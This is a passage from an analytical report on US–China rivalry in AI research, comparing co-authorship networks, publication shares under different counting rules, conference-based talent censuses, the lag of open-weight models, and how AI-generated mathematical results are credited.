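| Movement, 2000–2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
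| Towards China, no clear movement with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

These results show which way each country moved, and they can be misleading about where it stands. India moved away from the United States more than most countries did, yet the two still had a significant link in 2017–2021. Gallo and colleagues wonder whether India is becoming a pole of its own. Because they rescaled the paths, a small move has the same shape as a large one, although they also report how fast each country moved. The classification of borderline cases depends on the method. Australia and Spain moved closer to both poles according to the change in their scores, but sorting countries by the shape of their paths classed them as moving closer only to China.

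To check their results, Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with random networks made in a different way. A program picks two joint papers, one between countries A and B and one between C and D, and swaps the partners, for example linking A to D and B to C. Each country keeps the same number of collaborations, and after enough swaps the network is random.

The United States and China again diverged, and Britain and Germany again moved towards the United States. India, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan again moved towards China and away from the United States. But this time no country moved towards both. France, Israel and the Netherlands converged with only one of the two, and Canada, Italy and Japan with neither.

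Gallo and colleagues trust their main model more because the program used for the check may never make the network properly random. It accepts a swap with a probability of 1 divided by the product of the two links' paper counts. With two links of 1,000 papers each, it accepts one attempt in a million, so the strongest links barely change. This is a fair objection, especially for large countries. Still, their advice to governments relies heavily on the countries that connect both sides, and on Europe as a natural bridge. That group of connecting countries disappears when the null model changes, so it is a shaky basis for the advice.

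Adding citations in both directions into one score also hides who learns from whom. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers all of science, separates them. Chinese researchers had a much stronger tendency to cite American work than the reverse, and Americans had almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. Before 2010, researchers in other countries generally preferred American collaborators to Chinese, but this preference gradually reversed afterwards. This shift is consistent with the number of countries that moved towards China in AI.

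### What happened after 2021

Gallo and colleagues analysed joint papers published up to 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Evidence for later years comes from other databases and methods.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, used 1.4 million papers from the Web of Science and carried the story on to 2025. They divide it into four phases:

- 2000–2009: a network that Western countries led
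- 2010–2016: China's rise and the emergence of two poles
- 2017–2021: the peak of collaboration, despite growing political strain
- 2022–2025: a split that strategic rivalry drives

The peak in 2017–2021 can be consistent with Gallo and colleagues' finding that the United States and China drifted apart in the same years. Researchers can write more joint papers than ever even as the number falls further short of what a null model predicts.

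Zhang and colleagues also find that China leads in the number of AI publications, while the United States keeps its structural influence in the network. Wagner and Cai found the same pattern for science as a whole, using weighted links.

The latest phase has been attributed largely to political interventions and industrial strategy. The timing fits, but the pandemic also brought travel bans around 2020. If nearly all collaborations begin face to face, the bans would have reduced new ones, and the drop would show up in publications a year or two later, with or without export controls and security investigations.

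Machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's language models, seems to have followed the same course. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the international share of machine-learning papers fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the decline to fewer papers co-written by Chinese and American researchers. It also cites earlier Stanford University figures, in which the number of US–China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in the final year. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* describes a similar separation across 74 critical technologies.

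American and Chinese institutions still collaborate on AI research. At NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, 141 of the 5,290 papers in 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024, according to WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Will Knight, who wrote the article, had OpenAI's coding model write a script that searched the author fields for American and Chinese institutions, and he checked as many of the results as possible by hand. If the script missed 17 joint papers in 2025 and none in 2024, the share did not fall, so the count supports little more than the article's description, "fairly constant".

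Whether 3% is a lot depends on how many of the conference's papers have American or Chinese authors. A null model would need those totals, and WIRED doesn't give them. International collaboration is much more common in AI as a whole than the US-China figure suggests. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on an index that the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University compiled from 118,000 papers, covering the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. About 60% of the papers were collaborations between institutions, and 29.9% were between institutions in different countries. In the index, research in mainland China was the most concentrated on fashionable topics, while American research covered a wider range.

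### Shares of AI papers, and papers without a country

Author addresses are missing for a large part of AI research, which makes it harder to establish that China leads in volume. That claim still seems safer than any about networks, since it requires only a count of papers and their addresses.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024. China had 17.8% of them, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. The country was unknown for 39.3%, more than the combined share of China, India and the United States.

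The figures come from OpenAlex, which takes an author's country from the affiliation on the paper or infers it from the author's recent publications. Neither method works if the record omits or garbles the institution and the author has published little else. Inference can also go wrong for people who have recently moved. Stanford HAI thinks the 2024 jump in papers with no known country probably comes from changes in what the database records.

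China's share would stay at 17.8% if none of the papers with an unknown country were Chinese, and rise to 57% if all of them were.

| Country | Share if no unknown paper belongs to it | Share if every unknown paper belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 18% | 57% |
| United States | 7% | 47% |

These bounds are slightly rough. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, yet the published shares add up to 100%, so the total must be a count of credits rather than papers. That total would grow if some of the unknown papers turned out to have authors in several countries.

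The ranges overlap so much that the count alone can't prove China is ahead, but an American lead seems unlikely. China's known share of all papers is about 10.5 percentage points higher than that of the United States. To close that gap, the American share of papers with an unknown country would have to exceed the Chinese share by at least 27 percentage points. Among papers with a known country, China has 29.2% and the United States 12.0%.

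For the United States to be ahead, American papers would have to be missing author addresses far more often than Chinese ones. Some may be, because nearly a quarter of the 2024 publications came from repositories such as preprint servers, where American companies release a good deal of work. But excluding papers that are not in English probably removes more Chinese papers than American ones. A Chinese lead is much more likely than an American one, though its size is uncertain.

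Changes over time are even less reliable. Stanford HAI reports that the American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, the same year that the share of papers with no known country jumped. When more papers lack a country, every country's share falls even if its researchers publish as much as before, so missing data may explain part of the American decline.

By fractional counting, Hung gives China 35.9% of AI papers in 2025 and the United States 12.0%. These figures differ from Stanford's mainly because Hung's data contain affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications, and the shares are calculated from those alone. Either set of figures can be converted to the other's basis, assuming that the 51%, which applies to the whole database, also holds for 2025.

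| Figures | Year | Counting rule | Papers without a country | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, published | 2024 | Whole | Included in the total | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Stanford HAI, converted | 2024 | Whole | Left out | 29.2% | 12.0% |
| Hung, published | 2025 | Fractional | Left out | 35.9% | 12.0% |
| Hung, converted | 2025 | Fractional | Included in the total | 18.3% | 6.1% |

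Most of the disagreement between Hung's and Stanford's figures disappears once both use the same basis. A headline that China writes 36% of the world's AI papers and another that it writes 18% can therefore come from much the same records. The remaining differences may arise because fractional counting favours countries whose researchers write less with foreigners, the figures cover different years, and the two sources define AI differently. Hung's figures for 2025 are also provisional, since OpenAlex adds papers with a delay. If half of the papers lack a country, Hung's figures could range from 18% to 67% for China and from 6% to 55% for the United States, which are wider bounds than Stanford's.

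The ratio of Chinese to American papers avoids the problem with the total, provided that addresses are missing equally often for both countries. China has 2.4 times as many papers as the United States in Stanford's count and 3.0 times as many in Hung's. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* also uses OpenAlex but credits joint papers to both countries, and it finds roughly twice as many in 2025. Together, these counts suggest that China publishes two to three times as many AI papers as the United States.

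### What counts as an AI paper, and whose it is

The definition of AI can change the numbers even more than the missing addresses do. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports on a white paper by the Shanghai Institute of Scientific Intelligence, Fudan University and a research unit of the publisher Springer Nature. The white paper credits China with 273,900 AI publications in 2024. That is about six times the roughly 45,800 implied by Stanford's figures, and more than Stanford's total for the whole world.

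The white paper concentrates on AI as a tool in other sciences, while Stanford HAI counts only papers within computer science. A chemist who uses machine learning to predict molecular properties may well be an AI author under the white paper's definition but not Stanford's. Stanford's narrower definition seems better for identifying who could build an advanced AI system, but it still includes far more people than work on the strongest models.

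Articles can also be assigned to the country of the corresponding author, the person who deals with the journal. Each article has one corresponding author, and therefore usually one country, so this rule avoids both double counting and fractions. However, it gives the other co-authors no credit. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body in New York, published about 40,000 articles last year, and 40% of them had a corresponding author in China, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). That figure covers all of computing, not only AI, and only one publisher.

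### Concentration, and who gets cited

Hung's shares start in 2000, when the United States had 27.6% of AI papers and China had 4.9%. China caught up around 2005 or 2006, and the two were level again in 2016 and 2017 before China pulled far ahead. In between, China's share fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, which is unlikely to reflect a collapse in Chinese AI research. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which prepared the data, warns that updates and format changes in OpenAlex have affected the figures, and such changes may explain the drop.

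The effective number of countries, estimated from the shares of the 11 individual countries that Hung lists, fell from about 14 in 2015 to about six in 2025. The remaining countries are too small to change these estimates much. Hung's Herfindahl index also indicates rising concentration. With the European Union counted as a single unit and France, Germany and Spain left out as separate entries, it rose from 1,948 in 2020 to 2,578 in 2025, out of a possible 10,000.

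The concentration of AI papers has therefore increased over the past decade, and most of the increase comes from one country. In the network of world science, by contrast, the core of countries with many links kept getting wider. Both can happen at once because a country can gain links without others losing any, while its share of papers can grow only if other countries' shares shrink. The figure of six is an estimate based on papers with a known country. If the other half of the papers has a different mix of countries, the true number could be higher or lower.

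Highly cited papers might better indicate which country leads the field, but the ranking depends on how selective the measure is. Hung finds that, among the countries and blocs studied, China had about 48% of high-impact AI papers in 2025, compared with about 38% of all AI papers. In Stanford HAI's count of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, the United States still led China by 46 to 41 in 2024, compared with 64 to 33 in 2021. A publication with authors from several countries counts once for each country, so the totals across all countries exceed 100.

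A researcher can look up every missing address for the top 100 papers, but doing so for 100,000 would be impractical. Papers from industry fell from 19 of the top 100 in 2022 to six in 2024, even though companies were producing almost all of the models that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, considers notable.

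## AI researchers: where they trained and where they work

A company that stops publishing drops out of publication counts, but many of its researchers wrote papers before they joined it. Lists of conference authors can therefore serve as a rough census of the field's researchers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the latest such census in September 2026. In *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, they conclude that the United States and China are extending their lead while Europe falters. By their count, as The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports, 40.6% of the top researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, and 34.2% worked in the United States, down from 46.4%.

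Many of these researchers took a degree in one country and a job in another, so whether the leader has changed depends on whether the count uses the country of the degree or the country of the job.

### From conference papers to careers

Ma and Yang took papers accepted at NeurIPS and looked up where the authors had studied, earned advanced degrees and gone to work, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, had used the same approach for its Global AI Talent Tracker, which covered the 2019 and 2022 conferences. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the approach most fully.

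NeurIPS accepts between a fifth and a quarter of the papers it receives, so MacroPolo treats its authors as roughly the top 20% of the field. Because researching thousands of careers was impractical, the analysts drew a random sample of papers and looked up everyone on them. The sample had 675 authors on 175 papers for 2019 and 867 authors on 186 papers for 2022. The analysts used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to record each person's undergraduate university, the university of their highest degree, their current employer, and the country of each. They also recorded where the employer has its headquarters, so a researcher in Tencent's American office counts as working in the United States for a Chinese company. If an author listed several affiliations, they used the one in the email address.

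MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven percentage points, which is right for a sample of 186 papers. For 867 people drawn one by one, the margin would be about three points. But co-authors often work in the same place, so ten people on one paper are much weaker evidence of a country's share of researchers than ten people on ten papers. The real margin for that share is somewhere between three and seven points. A change of 17 points between two conferences is safely outside it, but a change of three or four points could be sampling error.

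Sampling by paper also favours prolific authors, because somebody with five papers at the conference is about five times as likely to be sampled as somebody with one. For the 2022 oral presentations, which MacroPolo uses as a proxy for the top 2%, the analysts looked up all 955 authors. That removes the sampling error, but not errors from out-of-date LinkedIn profiles.

Nationality is rarely public, so MacroPolo uses the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a proxy for origin. In an earlier study of NeurIPS 2018, MacroPolo (2019) identified 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, researched a random sample of 69, and used their undergraduate university as a first proxy for where they came from. The proxy misclassifies people who went abroad for their undergraduate degree. A student from Shanghai with a bachelor's degree from Berkeley counts as American, and a Vietnamese student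 with one from Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as Chinese. The first case is probably more common among NeurIPS authors, so the proxy probably understates how many of them come from China.

### Origin and workplace, 2019 to 2025

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the tracker's results for both conferences. For 2025, the workplace figures below come from Ma and Yang, and the origin figure comes from an analysis by *The Economist*, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

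| Share of sampled NeurIPS researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 34% |

The columns don't match exactly. Ma and Yang put the American share in 2022 at 46%, compared with 42% in the tracker, so the fall since then is either twelve points or eight, depending on which figure is used. *The Economist*'s analysis has 37% of top researchers working in China in 2025, four points below Ma and Yang's figure. Differences of this size are to be expected from separate samples, and the direction of change is the same in all of them.

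China was the largest source of researchers from the start, but until recently many of the people it trained worked in the United States. Of the 2019 researchers with a Chinese first degree, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones.

In 2019, 59% of the researchers worked in the United States and 27% of those had studied in China, so Chinese-trained researchers in the United States made up about 16% of the total. By 2022, the share working in the United States had dropped to 42%, but 38% of those had studied in China, according to the Paulson Institute figure in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which again gives about 16%. Over the same period, researchers from China rose from 29% to 47% of the total, and nearly all of the increase was among those working in China.

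This also explains two seemingly contradictory statements about the 2025 data. The Information reports that Chinese researchers increasingly choose to work at home, while IANS reports Ma as saying that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States has risen. If Ma means the share of America's researchers who come from China, both can be true, as they were between 2019 and 2022. In those years the Chinese-trained share of the American workforce rose from 27% to 38%, while the share of Chinese-trained researchers working in America fell from 56% to about 34%.

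NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, growth that the shares do not show. If the workplace shares hold for papers as well as for people, researchers in the United States went from the equivalent of about 840 papers to about 1,810, and those in China from about 160 to 2,150. On that estimate, the United States lost its lead even though its output more than doubled. The label "top 20%" also covers far more people than it used to. ICML, another of the three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 6,552 papers in 2026, according to the organisers' fact sheet (ICML).

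Researchers have also become less likely to work abroad, and China's rise is the largest example of this change. In MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), 42% of the 2022 group worked outside their country of origin, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 group had left India, but a fifth of those in the 2022 group had stayed.

China has had much less success with foreigners. Nearly 70% of Chinese-trained researchers were in China in 2025, according to City AM. Chinese-trained researchers make up half of all the researchers, so those in China account for about 35 of the 37 percentage points that *The Economist* credits to China. The other two points would be people who took their first degree elsewhere, but could also be due to rounding. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, while the Trump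 administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

### Staying and returning

The 2019 sample included 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions, and Sheehan and Zhuang checked where they were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. With a group of 100, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Historically, about 90% of Chinese students who came to the United States for a doctorate have stayed long term.

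The Economist's figures suggest a return rate well above Sheehan and Zhuang's one in ten. City AM reports that more of China's researchers choose to come home, and its numbers allow a rough estimate of how many. About three-fifths of those with a Chinese first degree continued their studies in China, so about two-fifths went abroad. Nearly 70% are in China now. If everyone who studied at home also stayed there, the other ten percentage points are people who studied abroad and returned, or about a quarter of those who left.

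The two figures describe different people. Sheehan and Zhuang followed a fixed group who were at American institutions in 2019. That group excludes anyone who had already gone home or who finished a foreign doctorate later. A conference census compares successive groups, each with its own newcomers. Suppose the 2025 authors include 100 people who had settled abroad by 2019, ten of whom have since returned, and 100 recent graduates of foreign universities, 40 of whom went straight home. The census would show a return rate of 25%, although only 10% of the older group returned.

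A second difference, which probably exaggerates the gap, is that Sheehan and Zhuang looked for all 100 people whether or not they still published, whereas a census counts only people with a paper at that year's conference. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for American companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Some of those 41 will have stopped publishing and so are missing from the 2025 census. Five of the ten who went to China became professors at leading universities, where publishing is part of the job.

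Too few of the older group moved to explain China's gain. If a tenth of the 56% who were in the United States had returned to China and nobody else had moved, the share of Chinese-trained researchers in China would have risen from 37% to about 43%. The rest of the increase, to nearly 70%, must come mostly from people who were not in the 2019 sample. The United States has therefore kept most of the Chinese researchers it had but attracts a smaller proportion of the new ones.

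Conditions in both the United States and China could explain why Chinese researchers stay in China. Sheehan and Zhuang list visa delays and proposed bans on Chinese students from 2018 onwards, a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed, and a shortage of flights. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ma also describes a push and a pull, and attributes the pull to a "formidable" Chinese AI industry. None of these studies separates the two, so they can't distinguish a student who stays in Beijing because Tsinghua has become excellent from one who stays because of visa delays.

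A headcount also gives everyone the same weight, which understates what the few returnees did. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Another founded a start-up, and two took leading posts at large technology companies.

The Straits Times reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. This widely repeated ratio almost certainly compares Chinese researchers in America with foreign researchers in China. IANS describes the one person as someone who moved from the United States to China, which might mean a Chinese returnee, but Sheehan and Zhuang found one returnee for roughly every nine who stayed, and the story is about China's failure to recruit foreigners.

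### Six counts of one conference

ICLR, the third of the big machine-learning conferences, met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, and several groups counted its authors. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, analysed more than 5,000 accepted papers, and a chart of the results went viral. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* compares the counting methods. The chart used whole counting by institution and showed mainland China well ahead, but that lead disappeared under fractional counting.

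| ICLR 2026, what the count covers | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, whole counting, top 50 institutions | 44% (mainland) | 32% | South China Morning Post |
| Papers, fractional counting | 28.1% (mainland) | 28.3% | South China Morning Post |
| Affiliations on poster papers | about 40% | about 30% | AI World |
| Affiliations on oral papers | about 30% | about 40% | AI World |
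| Entries in a conference database | 11,395 | 5,251 | Paper Copilot |
| Registered participants | 1,804 | 2,375 | ICLR |

The first two rows probably have different totals, since their shares add up to 76% and 56%. Even so, the ratio between the countries moved from 1.4 to 1.0, which suggests that papers from China list more institutions each. Mainland China trails by only 0.2 points in the fractional count, and Hong Kong has 7.7% by whole counting, so adding Hong Kong would almost certainly put China in front. MacroPolo does include Hong Kong in China.

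AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) counts posters and oral presentations separately. Only about 4% of papers become oral presentations, and American institutions do best among these. The United States also led clearly in MacroPolo's top 2% for 2022, and narrowly among the 100 most-cited publications of 2024. So the United States does better on more selective measures, although reviewers choose the oral papers and may favour authors or topics they know. AI World warns that its NeurIPS 2025 figures use affiliations from authors' online profiles, while its ICLR figures use those printed on the papers, so differences between the two conferences could reflect the change of source.

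The database figures in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* look like author entries, and they show more than twice as many for China as for the United States. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* shows only 1.3 times as many, 12,046 to 9,058. Part of the difference may be because the ICLR page covers all 19,809 submissions, while the NeurIPS page covers few rejected ones. Attendance, reported in the organisers' fact sheet (ICLR, 2026), is the weakest guide of the six because it depends on visas, travel budgets and the distance to Brazil.

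### A census that leaves out China

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a much broader dataset from the company Zeki, which identifies AI "authors and inventors" from research, data deposits and new models. In 2025 the United States had by far the most, with 220,520, followed by India with 50,460, Germany with 48,520 and the United Kingdom with 34,370. Switzerland and Singapore had the most relative to population, with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants each, compared with 65 in the United States.

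Zeki's data exclude China, so they can't establish Stanford HAI's claim that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. The American share is about 42% among the 21 countries listed. If China had as many authors and inventors as the United States, adding it would lower that share to 30%, and China could well have more. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* (2026) states that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, a claim that City AM traces to Digital Science. The definitions differ, so one can't simply add a Chinese figure to Zeki's list.

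Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. These figures imply that the inflow fell from about 55% of its 2017 level to 11% in a single year, which accounts for about half of the whole decline. Immigration policy is an obvious possible explanation, but so is a lag in the data, because somebody who moved in 2025 may not yet have published anything from the new address.

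The accompanying chart shows net flow into the United States (arrivals minus departures) as a 12-month rolling average. The average peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. India had the largest net loss, at 16.9, and Canada lost 7.1. If the averages are monthly, the United States gained about 300 people in 2025, or 0.14% of the 220,520 already there, and the gain at the peak was under 2%. A drop this large takes many years to change where most researchers are. The dataset leaves out people in China, so it may miss much of the exchange between China and the United States.

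### Which country leads under each rule

Papers are usually attributed by the address the author gives, which is in effect the workplace. People can be attributed by at least four different rules, and the choice of rule already mattered in 2019.

| Researchers at NeurIPS, assigned by | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | China (29% to 20%) | China (about 50%) |
| Graduate school | United States | Too close to call |
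| Workplace | United States (59% to 11%) | China (41% to 34%) |
| Workplace, students left out | United States | United States, narrowly |
| Employer's headquarters | United States | Probably China, by less |

The last two rows for 2025, and the one for graduate school, are estimates. About three-fifths of the half who first trained in China stayed there for graduate school, so at least 30% of all the researchers went to graduate school in China. The American figure is probably similar, since most of the 34% who work in the United States will have gone to graduate school there, as did some of those now in China. Researchers no longer need an American doctorate to work at the frontier. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's main papers whose affiliations are known had never had an affiliation outside China.

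The United States moves ahead of China when students are left out. According to City AM, nearly half of China's researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. If those proportions apply to Ma and Yang's shares, China's researchers who have finished their studies make up about 21% of the total, and those in the United States about 24%. The margin is small and the figures are rough, but they do show that much of China's lead consists of students who could still take their first job abroad.

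Counting researchers by the country of their employer's headquarters would move staff at American laboratories in Beijing and London into the American total, and staff at Chinese companies' offices in California into the Chinese total. Each researcher who moves between the two totals changes the gap by two, so closing the 6.4-point gap this way would take a net shift of 3.2 points to American employers, or about one in 13 of the researchers working in China. That seems unlikely, since nearly half of them are still at university. Including American laboratories in third countries would narrow the gap further, but the whole of the United Kingdom has at most 4% of the entries in the NeurIPS 2025 database, and many of those belong to universities.

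## Frontier model developers: what their papers leave out

A census of conference authors counts a student with one paper the same as an engineer who trains models at a frontier developer, an organisation whose models are at or near the highest capability of the day. By Stanford HAI's count of notable models, based on a snapshot of its list from 12 February 2026, the United States released 50 in 2025, China 30, South Korea five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong one each.

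Companies working without a university produced 87 of 2025's 95 notable models. Companies and universities jointly produced five, and a university on its own produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together about 44% of the list. Universities mattered more a few years ago. Stanford and Tsinghua have each produced 26 notable models since 2014, twice as many as Anthropic.

The country counts partly depend on the paper record, because a model is assigned to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it has an address there. The country counts add up to 89, so at least six of the 95 models have no country in the chart. The list is also curated, and it counts a small specialised model the same as a company's flagship.

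### How far apart the models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap in days between open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and proprietary models, which users can reach only through the developer's products or servers. For each open-weight model, he takes its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looks for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached that score.

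On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It is only a rough guide to the gap between countries. Some Chinese companies keep their best models proprietary, and if one of those is stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, China is less than three months behind on public models. But Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer.

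Lags are longer on other tests. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capabilities index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?*, which is undated, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public test questions from those with private ones.

| What the test measures | Best open-weight model | Lag | Source |
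|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| The same, American models only | Ergo (United States) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | Several | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months | Barry |
| 9 public benchmarks | Several | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
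| 8 private benchmarks | Several | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Public and private benchmark results may differ because developers can train on publicly available questions, deliberately or not. If so, the private tests are more reliable, and the lag is longer than the headline figure of three months.

China publishes two to three times as many AI papers as the United States, but its best downloadable model is at least three months behind the best American one. This is partly because most AI papers have nothing to do with the strongest models, and partly because the work that goes into those models is often not published.

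### Work that companies keep back

Companies wrote only 11.5% of the 2024 AI publications whose sector is known, according to Stanford HAI, although they dominate the list of notable models. Industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 to six in two years, but part of that fall may be a shift from solo papers to joint ones rather than companies withholding their best work. The industry category seems to cover only papers that companies wrote by themselves, while joint papers have a separate category. Google appears on seven of the 100 papers and Microsoft on five, so at least one of Google's seven must be a joint paper. The 2024 papers have also had less time to collect citations, so the list can still change.

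Omissions from the documents companies do publish are firmer evidence of secrecy. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training duration for several of their largest models.

Two reports on leading models show how much disclosure varies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a family of models from Google.

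| | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution on the title page | DeepSeek-AI | Google |
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active at a time | Not given |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | A "large-scale, diverse collection" |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | "Multiple" groups of 8,960 Google chips |
| Training effort | 2.788 million chip-hours | Not given |
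| Weights | Anyone can download them | Google keeps them |

Google's report describes how training continues on fewer chips after a local failure, which delays the run by tens of seconds instead of the ten minutes or more that engineers used to wait for healthy machines. It also reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Engineers can learn from these details, but outsiders can't work out the model's size from the report. DeepSeek's figures cover only the final training run and leave out earlier research and experiments.

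American companies also don't report the computing power behind their recent models, so Stanford HAI warns that nobody can fully substantiate a comparison with Chinese ones. Analysts estimate computing power from hardware and usage or by counting arithmetic operations. Where neither method works, they infer it from benchmark scores. Those inferred estimates can't be used to test whether more computing power produces better models, because they are based on the models' performance.

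A company can also delay a paper for months or decide never to write it. Nobody can count those papers, so the effect of such decisions on the publication record is unknown.

### One company, one address

The DeepSeek and Gemini reports disclose very different amounts of information, but each has one institution on its title page, so neither adds a link to a co-authorship network of institutions.

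Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, count 197 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 report. The report therefore adds 197 × 196 / 2 = 19,306 links to a network of people, but none to a network of institutions or countries, where a link must join two different ones. A company that published only reports like this would have a degree and a betweenness of 0 in the institutional network, however good its models were.

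According to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*, the team includes current students of Chinese universities. If one student from Tsinghua had listed the university alongside the company, co-authorship data would link DeepSeek to Tsinghua. Whether the company looks isolated or connected therefore depends on how affiliations are listed on title pages, even though the research could be exactly the same.

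The Gemini report's title page credits only the "Gemini Team, Google" and gives no city. Stanford HAI lists group authorship among the reasons some papers in OpenAlex have no country listed. Google has AI researchers in both London and California, but an analyst must leave the country blank or assign the paper to Google's American headquarters. Either choice leaves the London staff out of the British total.

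### Research by AI models, credited to others

In October 2026, university computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced, which they had simplified and strengthened. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refutes two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems, including finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Counting papers by author affiliation would credit this one to their universities and not to Anthropic.

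Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, measured how common such contributions have become in mathematics. They collected all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted on the field's main server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They then had a language model search each one for statements about AI use and required it to support every answer with a quotation from the paper.

Authors disclosed using AI in 3,575 papers. In 1,712 of these, AI contributed to the mathematics itself, most often by constructing a proof (1,225 papers). The share of all papers disclosing such a contribution rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in the first 20 days of August. Some authors surely use AI without mentioning it, so the true share is probably higher. Part of the growth could come from authors who already used AI and have started to report it.

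There is no settled way to credit AI models for mathematical results. Jin and colleagues mention an unreleased OpenAI model that found a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős, citing a paper by human mathematicians. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions has a mathematician and Claude Fable 5 as authors, and a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function has Claude as its only author. A bibliometric analyst would have to decide whether Claude has an institutional affiliation and, if so, whether it is Anthropic.

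The choice of whom to credit affects national totals. When the credit goes to the human authors, the United States and China together have about two-thirds of the country weight in papers with a substantive AI contribution. OpenAI's models appear most often in these papers, followed by Anthropic's. A mathematician in Lisbon who gets a proof from one of these models adds to Portugal's output. The totals then partly measure who has access to strong models and knows how to use them, and no longer show where the models were built. These figures are for mathematics, and the share in AI research may differ.

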